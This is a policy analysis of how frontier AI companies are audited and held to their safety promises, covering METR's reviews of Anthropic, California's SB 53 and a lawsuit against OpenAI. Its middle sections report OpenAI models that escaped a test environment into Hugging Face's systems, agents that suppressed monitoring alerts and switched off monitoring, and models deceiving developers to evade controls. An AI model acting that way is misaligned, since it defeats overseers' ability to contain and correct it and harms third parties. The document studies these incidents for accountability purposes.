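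The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released. They would check the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

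| Level | What auditors could establish | Recommended use or current state |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Baseline for all frontier developers; the best current practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More about risks across the company, with greater access and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
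| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

The gap between the second and fourth levels matters because an auditor can do everything that Brundage and colleagues consider possible today and still miss deliberate deception.

The proposal sets several conditions for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between an auditor and a developer would face a waiting period. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. The proposal also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. A new body, modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies, would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

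To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors on its premises, or use AI to summarise it. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The board, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Each finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held.

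Many of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and other organisations that assess AI companies or could do so. They know the practical difficulties well, but they also stand to benefit from more demand for audits.

### METR's review of the misalignment claim

Anthropic periodically publishes a report assessing how dangerous its models are. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July, after rating it very low in February. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm.

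Three METR researchers assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the report, which included passages the public could not read but was still Anthropic's account of its own evidence. This kind of review would be near the bottom of the proposal's scale.

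The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement will therefore be less reassuring as the models become more capable, unless the safeguards and training improve too.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This limits how much a finding of low risk should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader initially thinks a company's claim of low risk has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an assessment always confirms correct claims. If the assessment would catch four out of five wrong claims, a favourable result lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would catch only one in five, the chance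 falls only to about 8%. Nobody knows the real detection rate for misalignment.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers still cannot see the examples, but they now know that the published account was too favourable on this point, which a scorer working from public documents could not have told them.

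Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, none of which altered a conclusion. The review came out 97 days after the date it assessed. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, so by publication the review was partly a judgement about the past.

### Completed reviews and promised audits

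METR reviewed several of Anthropic's claims in 2026, and each time it agreed with the company's conclusion but criticised the argument for it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the same model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model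 automating a key field of research.

| Published in 2026 | Claim by Anthropic | METR's view of the claim | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Very low risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Several supporting claims were weak |
| May | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| October | Low risk from misalignment as of 15 July | Agreed, as a best guess | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
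| November | Low risk from automated research as of 15 July | Agreed | The models might have crossed a warning threshold |

METR's agreement with Anthropic in all four cases could mean that METR is too lenient, or that Anthropic was right about models that could not yet do enough damage. The published criticism is evidence that METR doesn't approve whatever it receives. But it doesn't show that METR would disagree when it should, because nobody has tested METR on a model known to be dangerous.

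Judging that risk is low is also different from auditing whether a company followed its procedures. The framework graders found that G42 and Anthropic both promised such audits about once a year. For each relevant clause, an auditor would have to look for records showing that staff did what it required, and report any exceptions. METR's four reviews assess arguments about danger, so they can't replace a procedural audit, even though they tackle a harder question.

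The two kinds of check can produce different results for the same model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the November review, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the company would have been wrong about its models' status under its own rules, even though the catastrophic risk was low. A company can also follow every step of its policy and still have dangerous models, if the policy sets its thresholds too high.

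An auditor who checks only for compliance has to accept the policy as written, even after a company loosens it, as xAI did with its limit on lying. Anthropic's August report lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so an auditor would have to judge the new thresholds as well as the company's compliance with them. The January proposal adds "industry best practice" to the test, which helps only if someone in the industry already has a good practice.

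In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts that there is much to audit yet. She considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. She would rather have outsiders investigate the open questions and publish as much evidence as they can. This is a good argument about claims that a whole system is safe, but it applies much less to promises such as running a particular test before a release, which an auditor could check now.

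### What the company still controls

Outside reviewers get access to a company's confidential information because the company agrees to it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators who would verify that the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke the authority of METR, an outside evaluator, whenever it likes. This difference is fundamental, although official status does not guarantee access either, as the Pentagon's inspector general discovered. If Anthropic did shut METR out, it would at least be doing so after a very public promise.

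Six METR employees received equipment, office space and nearly the same access to Anthropic's internal tools as the company's own risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the start of this arrangement on 15 October. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. 春夏冬's Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR employees' risk analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

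The power to redact can matter nearly as much as a veto. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

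METR had much more access in November than in the October review, but could show readers much less of the evidence it relied on. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate safety concern, but the same details are commercially valuable, and an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons. Cotra points out that published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. When the evidence has to stay secret, a second team could review it and publish whether it agrees.

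That would require more qualified people. Six evaluators can examine only a small part of what a large AI company does, and Gyges considers METR understaffed for the job. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Because the field is small, reviewers also tend to know the people they review. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. He is right that METR is not formally independent, but his claim that it cannot be a meaningful check goes too far, since the public has learned things from its reviews that were not in Anthropic's reports.

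Companies also have to consider whether a reviewer can protect their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

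### Whether it matters who pays

Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Studies of other industries suggest this condition is important.

The best experiment comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

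Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when 59% really did. They caught at most about one violator in eight. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over a limit. The new system also led plants to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, and how likely a false report was to come to light, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. Evidence on bond ratings comes closer. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, studied a period in the early 1970s when the rating agency Moody's charged bond issuers while its rival S&P still charged investors. Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose, and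 the difference disappeared. This was not a randomised experiment, but both agencies rated the same bonds, so the bonds' own quality is unlikely to explain the difference.

A rating is an expert's opinion about a future risk, which makes it more like METR's work than a pollution reading from a chimney. An AI evaluator that refused a company's money would still face some pressure, because the company also decides who gets access next time. Developers could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the reviewers, as the researchers arranged in Gujarat, but so few groups are qualified that the body would have little choice. Repeat checks would also be harder than measuring the same chimney again, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is misaligned.

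## Legal duties, investigations and lawsuits

A state prosecutor can demand files that a company could withhold from METR, but must identify a law the company may have broken.

Legislators can make a company's voluntary promise a legal duty, much as Congress wrote the Pentagon's civilian protection centre into law. Prosecutors can also use older consumer protection laws. A company may be free to test its models however it likes, but it may be breaking these laws if it tells customers that the tests are secure when they aren't. Regulators can also negotiate binding commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to a POLITICO report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta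 investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### What SB 53 requires

The text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have most of the duties:

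| Duty | Who has it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | The framework |
| Explain any material change to the framework within 30 days | Large developers | The new text and the reason |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise risk assessments | The report, which can be part of a system card |
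| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use of models | Large developers | Nothing |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | All frontier developers | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | The statements |

The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's own use of its models. The law sets no thresholds and requires no particular test. A company could meet the requirement to describe its approach to outside assessment by writing that it seldom asks outsiders to assess its models. But if a company makes a firm commitment in its framework, it breaks the law by failing to carry it out, whether or not anyone is harmed.

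Prosecutors can also use the ban on misleading statements. If a company breaches its framework by skipping a promised test and then announces that it complied, the announcement may be a separate violation. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This defence could decide disputes over wording, such as the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI could argue that it honestly read its framework differently from its critics.

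The duty to report incidents is narrow. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things: unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; a loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The last category excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An AI agent could therefore break into a hospital's computers and copy its records, and the incident would not be reportable if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived its developer.

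A developer may not punish a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections are strong, but an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but an analysis for the California Legislature lists their removal among the final amendments.

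The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain about a breach but cannot sue over it under SB 53.

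The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The one American law that made safety frameworks binding in 2026 may therefore not fully cover an AI company's work for the Pentagon.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach but is stricter in some respects. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours and face penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

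In the European Union, the legal duty comes from the AI Act, and companies can show they comply by following the voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code agrees to write a framework, as in California, and to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of its most capable models. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. The AI Office can demand documents and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

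The European system regularly supplies an official body with evidence, whereas California relies mostly on what companies publish and on somebody reporting a problem. But both let companies write much of the standard that officials will judge them by.

### A binding document and a voluntary one

Companies have a reason to promise less when the law holds them to what they write. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law. It was separate from, and thinner than, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety framework the company had kept since 2023. The compliance document covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, loss of control, the protection of model weights and the handling of incidents. Anthropic kept its more ambitious material in the voluntary policy, including a promise to pause development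 that it dropped two months later.

Anthropic explained that the voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. It had supported SB 53 partly because the law let developers choose how to carry out their safety measures. There is a good case for that freedom, because tests go out of date within months. A law requiring the best tests of 2025 would have obliged companies to keep running them after they no longer suited newer models. And if every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a fine, lawyers would remove the experimental ones, and outsiders would learn less about what the company was trying to do.

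Readers may mistake the ambitious document for the binding one. OpenAI also has two documents, the Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. A customer who read that OpenAI would halt development of a dangerous model would need to know which document contained the promise to tell whether California could enforce it.

SB 53 may apply even to voluntary policies. It defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies seem to fit that description. The law's ban on misleading statements is broader, covering anything a developer states about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could break the law by publishing a voluntary policy it never meant to follow, but it would be much harder to catch if it meant to follow the policy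 and later changed its mind.

### The Hugging Face incident and the "Critical" threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI models left an internal test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and within days outside experts asked whether OpenAI should have stopped developing the models.

OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. A model reaches that level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity across many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*,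 quotes Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, who thought that on "a plain reading" OpenAI's models had reached that level. Nathan Calvin of Encode also thought so, and asked whether OpenAI disputed it. OpenAI didn't answer that question, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

Johnson himself noted that the flaws the models used may not have covered "all severity levels", which would weaken the critics' case. But that requirement is only in the first definition, and the critics could rely on the second. They would then have to show that the attack was new in kind and that Hugging Face was well defended, which are both matters of judgement.

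Even if the models had reached the threshold, the promise allowed OpenAI to resume development once it had specified the standards. In the wording that Nolan quotes, OpenAI did not have to finish building the safeguards first. The promise was also in the voluntary document, so breaking it would not automatically have violated SB 53. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, but that did not establish whether the July models had also reached that level.

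It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the state. There were no reported deaths or injuries and no sign of a billion-dollar loss, so only the fourth category, deception of the developer, could apply. The exclusion for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because the models were taking a hacking test. But prosecutors would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and a model can leave a test environment without deceiving anyone.

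### From investigation to lawsuit

By early September Bonta had opened a formal investigation. At the end of the month his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, which it announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

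The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI's foundation and its operating company as defendants. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. He also claims that the way OpenAI tests its models is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community. A court can order the company to end such conduct. Prosecutors have traditionally used nuisance law against things like pollution, and Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

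The deception claim depends on comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did. All of the entries in the right-hand column are allegations:

| What OpenAI told the public, according to Bonta | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment |
| Its test environments were strong enough to contain the models | The environment was flawed and exploitable |
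| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the incident from Hugging Face, days later |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed protections while training and testing models |

The last allegation is weaker than it looks, because developers often switch off a model's safeguards for a test. Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses every question about hacking. Whether switching off the safeguards was safe here depends on how secure the test environment was. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. This allegation is the closest to what an ordinary audit would check, but the introduction to the complaint doesn't name the policies.

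SB 53 is not among the laws cited on the complaint's first page. It could still enter the case because the Unfair Competition Law lets a prosecutor treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, and SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws. But Bonta did not need SB 53 to sue, and the older laws suit his purpose better because SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to stop the unfair practices and return money that people and organisations lost. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

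The size of the fines depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. He writes that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000. If it instead counted one violation per misled customer, and there were a million of them, the defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

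OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He pointed to the detailed technical report that OpenAI had published since July, a separate independent report it had commissioned, and its stronger safeguards. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta, by contrast, complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

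These accounts are compatible on some points, since a company can publish a long report about one incident and refuse to list the others. No court has made a finding on either side. Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", the usual wording for claims that a plaintiff has yet to prove. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached Hugging Face's systems, but the parties dispute whether the company misled anyone and whether it should have foreseen the incident.

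A second lawsuit shows that private groups have much less evidence to work with than Bonta, who could cite what OpenAI had told his own office. On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents at several companies, and its opening paragraph relies on newspaper and television reports for them.

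### What a court can uncover

The figure of more than 80 losses of control shows what an official investigation can add, since someone scoring OpenAI's published documents could not have calculated it. It is still a poor measure of the company's safety, because the complaint's introduction doesn't define a loss of control and gives neither the period covered nor the number of tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures would be alarming in a thousand tests, but in ten million they might mean that OpenAI looks for failures carefully. Bonta says the company refused to give him detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, which he would need to distinguish between these possibilities.

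Legal compulsion is most useful for finding out what people knew. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs before the July incident, and those are very different failures. If a manager saw an alert and decided to carry on testing, OpenAI may have kept its promise of constant oversight but made a reckless decision. If nobody read the alert, there was effectively no constant oversight. A system card is unlikely to show which happened, but messages, alert logs and sworn testimony from the people on duty could. A judge can order a company to produce documents it would rather withhold, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution.

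Bonta went to court quickly, but a trial could be years away, and by then OpenAI will probably have replaced both the models and the test environment. The two sides may also settle, which could bring better safeguards sooner than a verdict would. But companies usually settle without admitting anything, so the public might never learn whether the alerts went unread. If the case goes to trial, the judge can seal trade secrets and details that would help hackers. SB 53 also exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law.

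Lawsuits also tend to come after harm has occurred. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot's effects on users, Boone reports, and Bonta's case began after Hugging Face noticed an intrusion. If Pusateri is right that every major AI company has found the same problem, the others have avoided a state lawsuit so far partly because their models did less visible damage. A company that broke the same promises but happened to cause no harm would not be sued.

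Bonta also cites two of OpenAI's own publications against it. In October the company reported that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and a month later it published research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. He is entitled to cite these publications, and they are relevant, but other companies' lawyers may now advise against publishing similar findings. Under SB 53, companies would still have to publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model, but the law doesn't require them to publish research of this kind.

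### The audits that California dropped

An auditor could look at test logs and unread alerts before anyone was harmed. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to have outsiders audit them every year on whether they followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed does not include it. The law firm Steptoe, in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, lists outside audits among the provisions of earlier proposals that were dropped.

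SB 53 therefore requires large developers to follow their frameworks but does not make anyone responsible for routinely checking that they do. A developer must report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it may report that they were not involved at all. The attorney general normally depends on published documents, incident reports, whistleblowers and complaints from watchdogs. The audit clause would not have helped in July 2026 even if it had been kept, but by the early 2030s it would have given California a yearly record of which promises companies kept and which they broke, including breaches that had caused no visible harm.

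In August 2026, a month after the incident, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 should require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told him that such rules might be necessary, but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology.

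OpenAI has already borne some of these costs, and described its own new controls as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". That gives it a commercial reason to want rivals to bear them too, but it doesn't make the proposal a bad one. Mandatory monitoring would probably have caught the July incident sooner if somebody had read the alerts, but each company would still be monitoring its own models.

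## Why stated safety goals weaken

Loosening a law such as SB 53 requires a legislative vote, but an organisation can loosen its own promise whenever its leaders agree. Some leaders publish a weaker version, and others leave the promise in place while the work behind it stops, as happened with the Pentagon's civilian harm plan. Researchers who study organisations described this gap between promises and practice long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks.

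### Formal policy and everyday practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them to, whether or not the policies help with the work. A school or hospital with the expected plans and procedures looks legitimate, which brings it money and political support. But following every policy exactly can interfere with the work, so staff keep the policy on paper and carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of policy from practice "decoupling". They also expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, because it would reveal that staff weren't following the policies.

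Stated safety goals can weaken without anyone lying. The people who write a policy may believe in it, while the people who must carry it out have other deadlines and a different boss.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two gaps. An organisation may not do what its policy requires, or it may do everything the policy requires without getting the intended result. They argued that the second gap was becoming more common because outsiders increasingly demanded proof that organisations carry out their policies.

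xAI's limit on lying is an example of both, because the company released a model that exceeded the limit, and a model within it might have been no safer.

Decoupling is a useful description, but it can fit almost any outcome, because a sceptic can dismiss a promise as empty whether or not the organisation keeps it. Testing whether a voluntary programme works requires measuring harm and comparing participants with organisations that made no promise.

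### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

US factories have to report their toxic emissions every year whether or not they have promised to cut them, so researchers can compare factories that made the promise with those that did not. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US chemical industry's trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to promise to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In the early years the association did not require outside inspections and had no real penalty for members that fell short.

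Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size and type. Then they checked whether members' facilities improved faster than other companies' facilities.

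Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. Companies with high emissions for their size and type were also more likely to join. Emissions fell across the industry during this period, so anyone who looked only at the members would have credited the programme with progress that other companies made without it.

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) and got a worse result for the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership cut industrial accidents by nearly 70%.

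One plausible explanation is that an accident injures a company's own workers and shuts its plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, voluntary safety programmes should work best where failure harms the organisation itself. Neither study tested this directly, but it fits several of the military and AI cases.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented change to an AI company's promise is Anthropic's. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out AI safety levels modelled on those laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at Level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic promised to make its model weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal before training a Level 3 model.

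Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected most changes to the policy to be incremental, and could imagine loosening it substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state rushing towards an imminent catastrophe. In a footnote, it ruled out treating its models as acceptable just because other companies' models were equally dangerous.

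In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement about a British government initiative, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the promised pause "perhaps the most notable aspect".

Later versions loosened the policy in several steps:

| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The interval between full rounds of tests rose from three months to six |
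| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below |
| May 2025 | The Level 3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause |

The October 2024 exception came with conditions. Anthropic wrote in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The exception was much broader than the 2023 emergency clause, and it relied on the comparison with competitors that the 2023 footnote had rejected.

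Some of the other changes were minor. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, which lists the company's own lapses in the first year. In one case, staff finished a round of tests three days late, and the company said the extra time had improved the tests. Doubling the interval was reasonable if the old schedule produced rushed tests, though it also made the rule easier to follow.

The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic activated its Level 3 protections that same month, for Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critique written at the time, noted that this was the first model to trigger them. Anthropic had narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. The company said the dangers at Level 3 did not warrant protection against employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. That may be right, but the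 argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards are now industry recommendations that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

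Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the catastrophic risks, and it would delay until it could do the same. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

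Anthropic kept the protections it already had. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for GovAI, point out that under the old policy Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

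Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post announcing the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slow to act and were putting competitiveness first. Some safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, for example, had judged its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

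The problems with the tests mattered because the old policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as above it. Anthropic adopted the Level 3 protections under this rule. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. Anthropic could manage this caution at Level 3, but at the next level the same uncertainty might have required a pause of years.

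### Pressure on the people judging the models

Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest inside account. He worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) takes significant responsibility for the change, which he had advocated for about a year.

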